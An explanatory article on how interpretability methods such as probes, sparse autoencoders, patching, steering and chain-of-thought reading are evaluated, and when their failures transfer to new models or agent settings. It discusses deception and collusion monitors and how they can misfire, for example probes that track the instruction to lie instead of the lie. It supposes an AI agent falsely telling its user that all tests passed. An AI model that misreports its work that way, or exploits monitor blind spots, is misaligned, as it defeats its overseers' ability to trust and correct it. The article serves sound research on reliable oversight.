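# When failures of interpretability methods carry over from one model setting to another

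## What interpretability methods do and how they are judged

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network represents or computes, either by examining the numbers inside it or by reading the text it produces. Researchers usually test a method on one model and one kind of input, and then they or others rely on it elsewhere, where it may not work. For example, a published detector of secret cooperation among AI agents separated colluding agents from honest ones almost perfectly in its first tests. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, added agents that were told to collude but refused, and the detector could not distinguish these agents from the colluders.

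### Activations and layers

A large language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen3-14B, the open model on which Mohsin and Rahman ran most of their tests, has 40 layers. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

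The numbers that the model computes along the way are its activations. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer as two additions to a running vector x:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward step transforms the vector x at each position separately. Each step adds its output to x, so researchers can treat x at any layer as the sum of contributions from everything before it. They call this sum the residual stream. Several of the methods below also assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors, and that a vector extending further along that direction represents the concept more strongly. This seems true of some concepts but may not be true of all.

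### One question, five methods

Suppose an AI agent writes software and runs tests on its code. One test fails, but the agent tells its user that all of them passed. It may have intended to deceive the user, or it may have misread the test log. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. By this definition, an agent that misread the log made a false statement but did not deceive anyone. The user sees the same message either way, so people look for evidence beyond the message.

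A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that researchers train on activations. For deception they would collect transcripts that someone has labelled deceptive or honest, run the model over them, and record the activation vector h at a chosen layer and token, often the last token of a message. Training then finds a vector of weights w and a constant b for which

score = w·h + b

comes out high on the deceptive transcripts and low on the honest ones. The dot means: multiply matching entries and add up the products. With only two numbers per vector, w = (2, −1), b = −0.5 and h = (1.0, 0.3) give a score of 2.0 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.2. In use, one activation vector from the software agent's report goes in and one number comes out.

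A probe's high score supports the claim that the activations at that layer contain information that separates the two groups of transcripts. People take it as a sign that the model is deceiving, which is a stronger claim. As Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a network can carry such information without using it. The two groups may also differ in more than deception. If the deceptive transcripts all happen to be long, a probe can do well by tracking length. Mohsin and Rahman use "contrast" to mean a comparison between two groups together with every way the groups differ.

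A probe can only find a concept that somebody thought of labelling. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without labels. It is a second, small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary, and researchers call the items features. The motive is that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, apparently because networks pack in more concepts than they have neurons. In the formulation of Zhang and colleagues, the SAE first computes a long list of feature strengths, a = σ(xW_enc + b_enc), where σ is a nonlinear function that can switch features off, and then rebuilds the vector as x̂ = aW_dec + b_dec. Training minimises

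‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The left-hand term measures the error in the rebuilt vector. The right-hand term penalises the total strength of the active features, which pushes most of them to zero. The dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the activation vector.

Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active, so the name is a guess from examples. For the software agent, the method takes the activations at the false sentence and returns a short list of named features with their strengths. A feature named "deception" may be active on texts about deception, such as crime novels, as well as on texts in which the writer deceives. An analyst who sees it in the list could therefore be wrong to conclude that the model represents its own report as deceptive.

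Activation patching tests whether particular activations affect the output. It needs two runs of the same model on inputs that differ in one respect. Suppose that in the first run the agent's instructions contain the sentence "the release ships only if the tests pass", and the agent reports a pass. In the second run, a sentence of equal length says that the release ships regardless, and the agent reports the failure. Researchers save the activations from the second run, then repeat the first run, replacing its activations at one layer and one token position with the saved ones. They let the rest of the computation proceed normally and measure the probability that the agent now writes "failed". If that probability is 0.1 in the first run, 0.9 in the second, and 0.5 after the patch, the patch has recovered half of the difference, (0.5 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1).

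Repeating this for every layer and position maps where in the model the sentence about the release affects the report. Papers often call the run with the behaviour of interest "clean" and the other one "corrupted". Some corrupt the input with random noise, while others swap a sentence. Patching supports a causal claim, but only about the inputs the researchers tried and only about what differs between the two runs. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate this with prompts that ask for the capital of Italy and the capital of France. Patching can locate what turns "Paris" into "Rome", but it can't explain why the answer is a city at all. By patching many components and the connections between them, researchers can assemble a circuit, a set of components that they claim carries out a particular computation.

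Steering also intervenes on the model, but it uses a direction instead of saved activations. A common way to find a direction v for deception is to subtract the average activation over honest examples from the average over deceptive ones. While the model runs, the researchers replace h with h + αv, where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes away from deception. The inputs are a prompt, a direction and a strength, and the output is the altered behaviour. Some people use steering only to control behaviour, while others use it as evidence that the model relies on v when it deceives. If a negative α makes the software agent admit to the failed test, that result is consistent with v representing an intention to deceive, but it fits equally well with v representing a habit of giving good news. A direction can mix several concepts, and steering along it changes all of them.

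Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In this method, a person or a second model reads that text and gives a verdict. A line such as "The user will be annoyed about the failure, so I will say it passed" would be about as direct as evidence of intent can get, provided that the written reasoning reflects the process that led to the report. Sharkey and colleagues allow that reading the chain of thought could count as an interpretability technique, since it aims to explain a model's decisions, but they add that it makes no direct use of the model's internals. Unlike the other four methods, it doesn't require access to activations.

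These methods support claims of different strength. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims using a three-level scale from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest level is association, where A goes along with B. The next is intervention, where changing A changes B. The highest is counterfactual, where changing A would have changed B for one particular input. Evidence at one level is not enough to support a claim at the next level up. Probes, SAEs and reading a chain of thought give evidence of associations. Patching and steering measure the effects of interventions, usually averaged over a set of prompts. The question about the software agent is counterfactual, because it asks what the agent would have written in one report, on one occasion, if something inside it had been different.

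### Settings, and two kinds of failure

A setting is the combination of model, training, inputs, surrounding software and number of interacting agents in which someone uses a method. The source setting is where researchers found a result, and the target setting is where someone wants to apply it.

Each part can change while the others stay the same. The company in the example might replace its model with a newer one or train the same model further on its own code, which changes the weights even if the product keeps its name. Inputs differ in language, length, topic and wording. The surrounding software is everything that turns a model into an agent. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) lists perception, which converts inputs such as a web page into tokens, along with memory, reasoning, actions and a monitoring step that compares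 outcomes with expectations. An action changes the environment, which then supplies the next input, so by the thirtieth step the text the model receives comes as much from the software and the agent's earlier choices as from the user. With several agents, each one's messages also become inputs to the others. Moving from a laboratory test to a product tends to change most of these parts at once.

A system failure is a fault in what the AI system does. For example, Aghzal and colleagues study web agents that try to click on page elements that do not exist. Such a click is a system failure whether or not anyone examines the model's internals. A method failure occurs when an interpretability method gives a wrong or unsupported answer to the question at hand. If a researcher found a direction in the activations that predicts these clicks and claimed without testing that it causes them, that would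 be a method failure.

A system failure and a method failure can each happen without the other. If the software agent lies and the probe raises an alarm because of the lie, the system has failed but the method has worked. If the agent is honest and the probe raises an alarm anyway, only the method has failed. The method also fails if the agent lies but the probe raises the alarm for an unrelated reason, such as the length of the conversation. The alarm is then correct but unsupported, and nobody will notice the problem until the probe flags long conversations in which the agent is honest.

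### Where the right answers come from

To find out how often a method is right, evaluators need cases where they already know the answer. Such cases are hard to get for deception. Smith and colleagues argue that a reply that looks deceptive may instead be a conditioned response, as in a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. It may be role-play, if the prompt places the model in a story and the model plays a liar. Or the prompt may have changed what the model treats as true, so the false statement is sincere.

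The software agent could fit the first of these descriptions, perhaps because its training data contained thousands of reports that end with "all tests passed". Evaluators can check by varying what the user can see. An agent trying to mislead has little reason to claim a pass when the user has the failing log open, whereas an agent writing the phrase by reflex would still write it. Such checks take work for every example, and any label they get wrong affects every score that the evaluators compute from it.

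Some methods have their own measures. For an SAE, researchers replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions of them and measure how much worse the model predicts text. They judge a circuit by how closely it reproduces the whole network's behaviour, whether it includes unnecessary parts, and whether it leaves out parts that matter. For steering, Aghzal and colleagues count both the bad actions it corrects and the good actions it spoils.

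### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Probes and other detectors produce scores, and papers in this literature often report measures of those scores. Positives are the episodes a detector should catch, and negatives are the rest. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. For example, if two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and three negatives score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the positive scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

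To raise alarms, a detector also needs a threshold, the score above which it reports a positive. The false-alarm rate is the share of negatives that score above the threshold, and recall is the share of positives that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. Evaluators therefore often choose a false-alarm rate first, such as 1%, use negatives to find the threshold that produces it, and report the resulting recall.

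A high AUROC does not guarantee good recall at 1% false alarms, as *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in tool-using agents, also notes. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, most of which no one would use in a monitor. Suppose five of 100 negatives score above every positive and the other 95 score below every positive. The AUROC is 0.95, but at 1% false alarms only one negative may exceed the threshold, so the threshold must be above every positive and recall is zero.

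Then there is the question of how rare the positives are. Suppose that a company monitors 1,000 episodes, 10 of which involve deception, with a detector that has a recall of 0.80 at 1% false alarms. It catches 8 of the 10. It also raises an alarm on 1% of the 990 honest episodes, which is about 10. Of roughly 18 alarms, 8 are right, fewer than half. In general, if π is the share of positives (the base rate), r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

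rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Many tests use about as many positives as negatives. With 500 of each, the same detector would produce 400 correct alarms and 5 false ones, so nearly 99% of its alarms would be right. With 10 positives among 10,000 episodes, it would produce 8 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so about 7% would be right. AUROC, recall and false-alarm rate are identical in all three cases. A detector can therefore become much less useful in a new setting because what it detects is rarer there, even if it scores positives and negatives exactly as before.

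The unit of a false-alarm rate also matters, because when an agent runs for a long time, a rate of 1% per message flags many more honest runs than a rate of 1% per episode. If an honest run contains 50 messages and each has an independent 1% chance of setting off the alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Messages from the same run resemble one another, so the true figure would probably be lower, but it would still be far above 1%.

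## What justifies carrying a finding to another setting

A company that monitors AI agents usually has too few confirmed cases of deception to measure a detector's recall, so it relies on the recall reported in a published test. Critics may read in one paper that a probe failed and predict that probes will fail on the company's agents too. Both are carrying a finding from a source setting to a target setting, and they need a reason to think that whatever produced the finding is also present in the target.

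### Whether two models share a mechanism

One possible justification is that different neural networks form similar features and circuits. Chris Olah and colleagues set out this idea, called the universality hypothesis, in a 2020 essay on circuits. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) quotes their account of its implications. If the strongest form of the hypothesis is true, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and consult it for each new model. If the hypothesis is mostly false, they would have to study a few important models one at a time and hope that those models stop changing. Olah and colleagues also allow for an intermediate case in which some lessons transfer and others don't.

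Testing the hypothesis on a particular circuit requires a criterion for when two circuits count as the same. Circuits are often made of attention heads, several of which work in parallel in each layer. For each token, a head assigns weights that add up to 1 across that token and the earlier ones, then draws information from them in those proportions. Papers tend to report a circuit as a list of heads, such as head 1 in layer 3. But the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 1 in layer 3 of another model to do the same job.

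Trott therefore proposes five axes along which a mechanism may correspond across models. Induction heads, which continue repeated text, illustrate them. If "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier and the text now reads "Ada", an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely. Two models correspond functionally if both contain heads that do this, wherever those heads are. They correspond developmentally if the heads form at a similar point in training, and positionally if the heads are in the same layer or at a similar relative depth. They correspond relationally if the heads connect to other components in similar ways, for example if the induction head in each model works with a head that attends to the previous token. They correspond configurationally if the components occupy a similar region in the space of weights or activations. Trott reads earlier work as showing that induction heads correspond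 well on the first four axes. He thinks that only the functional axis is strictly necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing, and that agreement on the others makes the claim more secure.

He then tested timing and position on a simpler component, heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. His models came from Pythia, a family of open language models. He used four of the smaller sizes, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, because for each of these there are nine versions that differ in the random seed, which among other things sets the initial weights. He ran each model at 16 points in its training on ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For a sentence of n tokens, he scored each head by

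R = (1 / (n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1), summed over i = 2, …, n

where A(i, i − 1) is the weight that the head puts on token i − 1 when it processes token i. If a head gives the preceding token weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in a four-token sentence, its score is 0.8.

Strong previous-token heads consistently appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion of the 300 billion tokens each model eventually saw. One curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation. The average correlation between growth curves was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for two different sizes. Any curves that rise from near zero to a plateau would correlate strongly, so the shared timing of the heads' appearance is more informative. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and ended up with stronger ones.

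Position was much less consistent. Among the nine 14-million-parameter models, which differ only in their seed, the heads formed in layer 3 in some and layer 4 in others, and agreement between sizes was low. The claim that these heads appear after about 2 billion tokens would thus have carried over from one Pythia model to another, but the claim that they are in layer 3 would have failed even among the 14-million-parameter models. A trained probe reads one layer through one fixed set of weights, so reusing it in a second model requires positional and configurational correspondence. Evidence of a shared function doesn't establish either.

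Trott measured only where the heads attend, not whether the models use them to predict text, so his experiment does not show whether findings generalise along the functional axis. He also deliberately chose an easy case, with simple heads and models that share an architecture and training data, reasoning that findings that do not generalise there are unlikely to generalise anywhere. Harder cases are difficult to study because few other developers release several seeds and intermediate checkpoints.

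Even if automated tools let researchers search every new model for circuits from scratch, the question would remain. Trott argues that researchers would still need a theory of which models resemble one another to make sense of the results. A more basic problem arises when the concern is method failure, because rerunning a method on the new model doesn't show whether its result there is right.

### What the source experiment established

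Researchers need to be clear about what they found before they apply it to another setting. Joshi and colleagues ask them to state the estimand, which is the exact quantity that would answer their question; the class of interventions they consider; and the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations their evidence cannot tell apart. They illustrate this with refusal, where a model declines a request.

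Suppose researchers collect prompts, label each by whether the model refused, and train a probe on the activations h at one layer. They are estimating whether h predicts refusal, that is, whether p(refusal | h) differs from p(refusal). An accurate probe shows that refusal is decodable from this layer. Since the researchers haven't intervened on anything, they can't conclude that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer might represent some other concept that affects both h and the decision to refuse.

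Now suppose the researchers overwrite h with a chosen value h̃ and run the rest of the computation. They compare p(refusal | do(h := h̃)) with the ordinary refusal rate, where "do" marks a value set from outside. If the rate changes, they can say that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions they tested. According to Joshi and colleagues, this doesn't identify *the* refusal mechanism, since other pathways may also produce refusals, and it doesn't show what will happen with new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally decline.

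Finally, the researchers could take one prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded and ask what change to the activations would have made the model refuse in that same run. This is a counterfactual question, at the top of Pearl's scale. A correct answer covers only that run unless the researchers also have a structural model, an account of what causes what inside the network. Moving up the scale strengthens the claim about the source but does not by itself extend it to more inputs.

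The explanations that the original evidence leaves open matter most when carrying a finding to a new setting. Suppose the model in the probe study refused every request on a dangerous topic and answered everything else. A direction representing dangerous topics would then fit the data as well as one representing refusal. This ambiguity does no harm if the target setting contains only those two kinds of request. But if users there also ask for summaries of news reports about bombings, which the model writes, a probe that detects the topic will report refusals that never happen. One can therefore list the remaining explanations and check whether they make the same predictions for the target. Where the predictions differ, only evidence from cases that distinguish the explanations will help. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh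 the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

In a pilot study of 50 papers and 186 claims, roughly half the claims were judged to have wording that could suggest more than the method had established. The study calls these potential gaps because a verb such as "encodes" may be a habit of the field rather than a causal claim.

Not everyone agrees that this much precision is worth the effort. In a 2025 essay, Neel Nanda and colleagues recommend choosing measurable proxy tasks that bear on an ultimate goal and judging methods by their success on them. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would also solve the proxy but fail on the ultimate goal. That seems right for transfer, but it leaves room for a compromise, since testing a method on several very different proxies may often be the easiest way to rule out such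 explanations.

### Transporting an error rate

Statisticians and social scientists have long worried about whether an experiment's result holds for people outside it. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, formalise one version of this problem as transportability, which they define as a licence to apply causal effects learned from experiments in one population to another where researchers can only observe. In their view, the older literature mostly lists threats to generalisation and rarely states the assumptions that would justify it. They say researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because threats are safer to cite.

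Their remedy is to draw the assumptions as a causal graph, called a selection diagram, which records what the two populations have in common and where they may differ. Researchers can use the diagram to work out, before seeing any data, whether the effect in the target population can be inferred from the experiment and which further measurements they would need. Sometimes no measurement of the permitted kind is enough. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim, 2013) addresses how to decide whether the effect can be inferred, given an arbitrary diagram.

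The simplest case is enough for most of what follows. Let z stand for a condition that affects how often a method errs, such as the length of the input. Suppose that source and target differ only in how common each condition is, so that the error rate within each condition is the same in both. Writing P for the source and P* for the target,

P*(error) = Σ P(error | z) P*(z), summed over all conditions z

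Suppose a method errs on 10% of short inputs and 60% of long ones. In a source setting where 90% of inputs are short, its overall error is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.15, or 15%. In a target setting where only 20% are short, the same method with the same two error rates has an overall error of 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.50, or 50%. Predicting the target's overall error therefore requires the two separate rates and the proportion of short and long inputs in the target, because the source's 15% would be a large underestimate.

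If the source test used 1,000 inputs, only 100 were long, so the 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Most of the target inputs are long, so most of that uncertainty carries over, and the estimate for the target ranges from about 42% to 58%.

The target error is much harder to estimate if a condition never occurred in the source. Suppose the researchers tested only short inputs and found an error rate of 10%. The error rate on long inputs, q, could be anything from 0 to 1. If 80% of the target inputs are long, the target error is 0.02 + 0.8q, which lies somewhere between 2% and 82%. Testing more short inputs would make the 10% more precise but wouldn't narrow this range. To narrow it, the researchers need either results on some long inputs or an argument that length doesn't affect the error rate. Much of the interpretability literature tests single prompts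 and includes no agent runs, so it leaves the error rate on agent runs unknown in the same way.

The assumption that only the mix differs can also fail. An input in the source may be long because a user pasted in a contract, and an input in the target because an agent has been working for thirty steps. The method's error rates on these two kinds of input may be largely unrelated. Or length may merely be correlated with the real cause of the errors. For example, the method might err on computer code, and long inputs in the source might happen to contain more of it. In the target, the surrounding software might add a standard preamble to most messages, which makes them long without adding code. If the share of code is the same and the preamble does not affect the method, its error stays at 15%, but the formula applied to length wrongly predicts 50%. This is why Pearl and Bareinboim insist that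 the right correction depends on the causal relationships involved.

Narrower conditions make it more plausible that error rates are stable within each one, but they also leave fewer source examples in each condition and more conditions with none. Knowing why the method fails helps a great deal in choosing the conditions, though it cannot remove the trade-off.

### Four causes of failure

Interpretability methods seem to fail for four main reasons, each of which suggests different settings where the failure will recur. This grouping is inferred from the cases in this literature and is not an established taxonomy.

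| Cause | What goes wrong | Where to expect it again |
|---|---|---|
| A proven limit | The method's output cannot settle the question, however carefully people apply it | Wherever the assumptions of the proof hold |
| A violated assumption about the model | The method presupposes something false of the network, such as one direction per concept | In other models of which the assumption is false |
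| The data the tool was fitted on | The tool learned something that merely accompanied the concept in its examples | Wherever people reuse the tool, or refit it on similar data, and the two come apart |
| The design of the test | The test gives the wrong verdict on the method | Wherever people reuse the test; the method itself may be better or worse than it looked |

The causes can combine. If a probe has learned the length of transcripts instead of deception, it will still score very well on a test drawn from the same data set. Researchers would need a new test to discover the problem before they could fix it with new training data. When the cause of a failure is unclear, trying a remedy can help identify it. If the failure disappears after refitting on better data, it probably did not come from a proven limit.

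### A limit that holds by proof

The clearest example of a proven limit concerns feature attribution, an older family of methods that score how much each part of a model's input contributes to the output. Here "feature" means an input, such as a pixel or an applicant's credit score, not an entry in an SAE's dictionary. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over some baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used methods, have both properties.

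People use such attributions to answer questions like "would a higher credit score improve this applicant's chances?", but the attributions can mislead them. Suppose a bank's model uses only the credit score. In model A, the probability of approval rises steadily from 0 at the baseline score to 0.5 at the applicant's higher score, and keeps rising. In model B, it rises to 0.8 halfway between the two scores, falls to 0.5 at the applicant's score, and keeps falling. Because there is only one feature, completeness makes its attribution 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 in both models. Yet a higher score would improve the applicant's chances under model A and reduce them under model B, because the effect of raising the score depends on the slope at the applicant's score, while the attribution depends on the difference in probability between that score and the baseline.

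The main theorem generalises this. Consider any rule for guessing from the attribution whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. Let its specificity be the lowest probability of a correct guess over all models in which raising the feature raises the output, and its sensitivity the same for models in which it lowers the output. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each, and always answering "lowers" has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Both pairs sum to 1, and no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a higher sum. The proof constructs a model with any chosen attribution value and any chosen behaviour near the input.

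The theorem assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to include simple functions made of straight pieces. Ordinary neural networks satisfy the richness assumption, but linear models do not, and for linear models the attributions are correct. The limit also depends on the method, because for a sufficiently small change in the input, the plain gradient (the slope of the output at that input) gives the correct answer where SHAP and Integrated Gradients may not. One can also always query the model directly. In an example with ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect over 90% of cases in which a small change matters, with no false alarms, provided that the model's output does not change too abruptly.

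### Why a counterexample is not a failure rate

If a vendor promises that a positive attribution always means that raising the feature raises the output, model B refutes the promise. One counterexample is enough because the promise covers every model, but it doesn't show how many of the bank's actual models resemble B. In the formula above, the proof establishes that errors occur under some conditions z, but it doesn't determine P*(z), the share of such conditions in the target. That share could be close to zero, because training may rarely produce models like B, or it could be large.

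Calculating a failure rate requires specifying which models to average over. Bilodeau and colleagues do this in two ways. They first take a family of very simple curves, axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, and show that under mild conditions on the baseline the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and a half of the time. This failure rate applies to a population of models that nobody deploys.

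They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets, and compared the attributions with what happened when they varied the inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Simpler local methods, including the gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data but no better than guessing on the images, perhaps because networks trained on tabular data learn simpler functions. These experiments are evidence that the theorem matters in practice, but they used small networks and image classifiers, so they don't provide an error rate for attributions in a large language model.

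*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a more recent result of this kind, proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are correlated. The four-line proof by contradiction starts from the Rashomon property, which is roughly that equally good models can rely on different features. If one accurate model uses income and another uses spending, a ranking that stays the same for both must be wrong about one of them. A computer can check each step of the formal version, written in the proof language Lean, which all but rules out mistakes in the derivation. Users still have to find out whether their own models have the Rashomon property.

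### A failure that depended on the test

The best-known empirical failure in the same family carries over less widely, though it looks just as serious at first. Saliency maps are attributions for images. They highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the classifier at all. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and compared the maps before and after. In another, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised the wrong labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that barely changes in these tests cannot be explaining what the network learned.

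Maps from plain gradients and from a method called GradCAM changed when layers were randomised. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same however many layers were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in an image without using a classifier. Maps from Integrated Gradients still looked right to the eye after randomisation, but their pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that visual inspection is a poor guide, and that methods which fail the tests are unfit for tasks such as debugging a model.

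Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images may have determined the outcome. MNIST, a standard data set, consists of handwritten digits on an empty background. A map for a trained network should highlight the digit, but a map for a random network may well do the same, because there is nothing else in the picture. The two maps would then look alike even if the method were perfectly sensitive to the network.

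To separate these explanations, they designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than a random one. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the images and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. They also paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and used only one of the two to determine the label. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation gave different maps for trained and random networks, and it highlighted the relevant object about as well as the plain gradient did.

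Yona and Greenfeld write the effect of training on the map for an image x as a weighted sum over tasks t:

Λ(x) = Σ (S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)) P(t | x)

Here S(x; M_t) is the map for a network trained on task t, and S(x; M′) is the map for a random network. The sum has the same form as the one for transporting an error rate. For Guided Backpropagation, the difference is near zero on ordinary digit recognition and well above zero on the redesigned tasks. A conclusion drawn from the ordinary task alone therefore does not hold for the method in general.

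Their reply does not fully rescue the method. Their evidence is mainly example maps, the kind of evidence Adebayo and colleagues warned about. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, which suggests that under certain conditions Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, and this would not depend on the task. For pictures of single, centred objects, the method's maps still look the same for trained and untrained networks. The new tasks do show that this failure can't be assumed to carry over to images with several objects. Yona and Greenfeld add that their revised check is easy to pass, so passing it is weak evidence that a method works.

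### Whether judging similarity requires knowing the target

All of this assumes that we can find out whether the target setting resembles the source in the ways that matter. We need to know this to justify carrying a result over, but if we knew that much about the target, we could have answered the question there directly, without the source. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a discussion of the book, Trott suggests that many of the problems in research on language models are fundamentally questions about the limits of extrapolation.

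Using the formula for error rates can lead to circular reasoning. The formula requires P(error | z) to be the same in both settings. The obvious way to check this is to measure the error in the target setting under every condition, which leaves nothing for the formula to predict.

Steel's answer is a procedure he calls comparative process tracing. The researcher first works out the stages by which the cause produces the effect in the source, then compares the source and target only at the stages where they are likely to differ in a way that would change the outcome. An early difference can matter only if it affects later stages, so checking a late stage can make it unnecessary to check the earlier ones. A toxicologist who knows that a substance causes tumours in rats can compare how rats and people break it down, without waiting for people to develop tumours. The procedure requires some knowledge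 of the target, but less than a full answer to the original question. Steel also requires an account of extrapolation to work when the two settings differ in some relevant respects, since they nearly always do.

For an interpretability tool, the stages might be the input text, the activations at the chosen layer, and the score. A company that wants to move a deception probe from chat to agent runs will have few confirmed deceptive runs but many that it can confirm were honest. It can still measure the false-alarm rate by applying the probe to the honest runs with the threshold used for chat. If the probe flags 20% of them, compared with 1% of honest chats, the false-alarm rate has not carried over. How much more the company needs to check depends on the cause of the failure it is worried about. If the failure follows from a theorem, the company only has to confirm that its model and method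 satisfy the theorem's assumptions, which requires no labelled runs.

Process tracing reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it. Even if the honest runs score as they did in the source, the company still doesn't know how deceptive runs will score. Tracing may also show that a failure will recur without showing how often. It also requires understanding the mechanism in the source. The probe's own calculation, w·h + b, is easy to inspect, but most of what anyone knows about how the network computes h comes from interpretability methods whose reliability is itself in question.

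## Probes that read the instruction instead of the behaviour

To train a probe for deception, researchers need examples of a model deceiving someone, and the easiest way to get them is to tell a model to deceive. The instruction then appears in every deceptive example and in no honest one, so the probe may learn to detect the instruction rather than the deception. Because this failure comes from the probe's training data, researchers can check for it by changing that data.

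Suppose researchers tell 100 models to lie and they all do, while another 100 models get no such instruction and are all honest. A detector that responds only to the instruction catches all 100 lies with no false alarms, even though it doesn't measure whether a model lied. If the researchers then add 50 models that received the instruction but refused to lie, the detector wrongly flags all 50.

| | Lied | Stayed honest |
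|---|---|---|
| Received the instruction | 100 | 50 (added later) |
| Did not receive it | 0 | 100 |

The detector also flags the 50 refusers, which are a third of the 150 honest cases, so its false-alarm rate rises from 0 to 33%. Its AUROC falls only from 1 to 0.83, because the liars still score higher than the 100 models that got no instruction, and their ties with the refusers count as half. The AUROC drops to 0.5 only if the researchers compare the liars with the refusers alone. The table includes no models that lied without being asked to, and this detector would miss them.

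### How training picks up the instruction

Real activations probably contain information about both the instruction and the lie, and a probe can rely mostly on the instruction. Suppose the instruction raises one entry of the activation vector from 0 to 4, and lying raises another from 0 to 1. Honest models without the instruction are then at (0, 0), and instructed liars are at (4, 1). A simple way to fit a linear probe is to use the difference between the two group averages as the weights, which gives w = (4, 1), and set the threshold halfway between the groups' average scores. The liars score 4 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 17 and the honest models score 0, so the threshold is 8.5.

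A refuser at (4, 0) scores 16, and the probe flags it. A model at (0, 1), which lies without an instruction, scores 1, and the probe misses it. The weights w = (0, 1) would also have separated the original two groups perfectly, and would have classified both of these models correctly, but nothing in the training data favours them.

Mohsin and Rahman treat what a probe has learned as a property of the groups it was trained and tested on. They would attribute an AUROC to a variable only if the two groups differ in nothing but that variable and what the agents write as a result. They apply this rule to groups of agents by testing collusion probes with agents that refuse. They also report that Kumar (2026) found that deception probes in single models responded to a deceptive prompt whether or not the model went on to deceive.

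### Deception probes and the prompts behind them

The best-known deception probes come from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes how one of them was made. Its training data contains each true scientific statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. The model says nothing false in either case, so the label only records which instruction it received. Presumably the hope is that an instruction to be dishonest puts the model in the same internal state as real deception.

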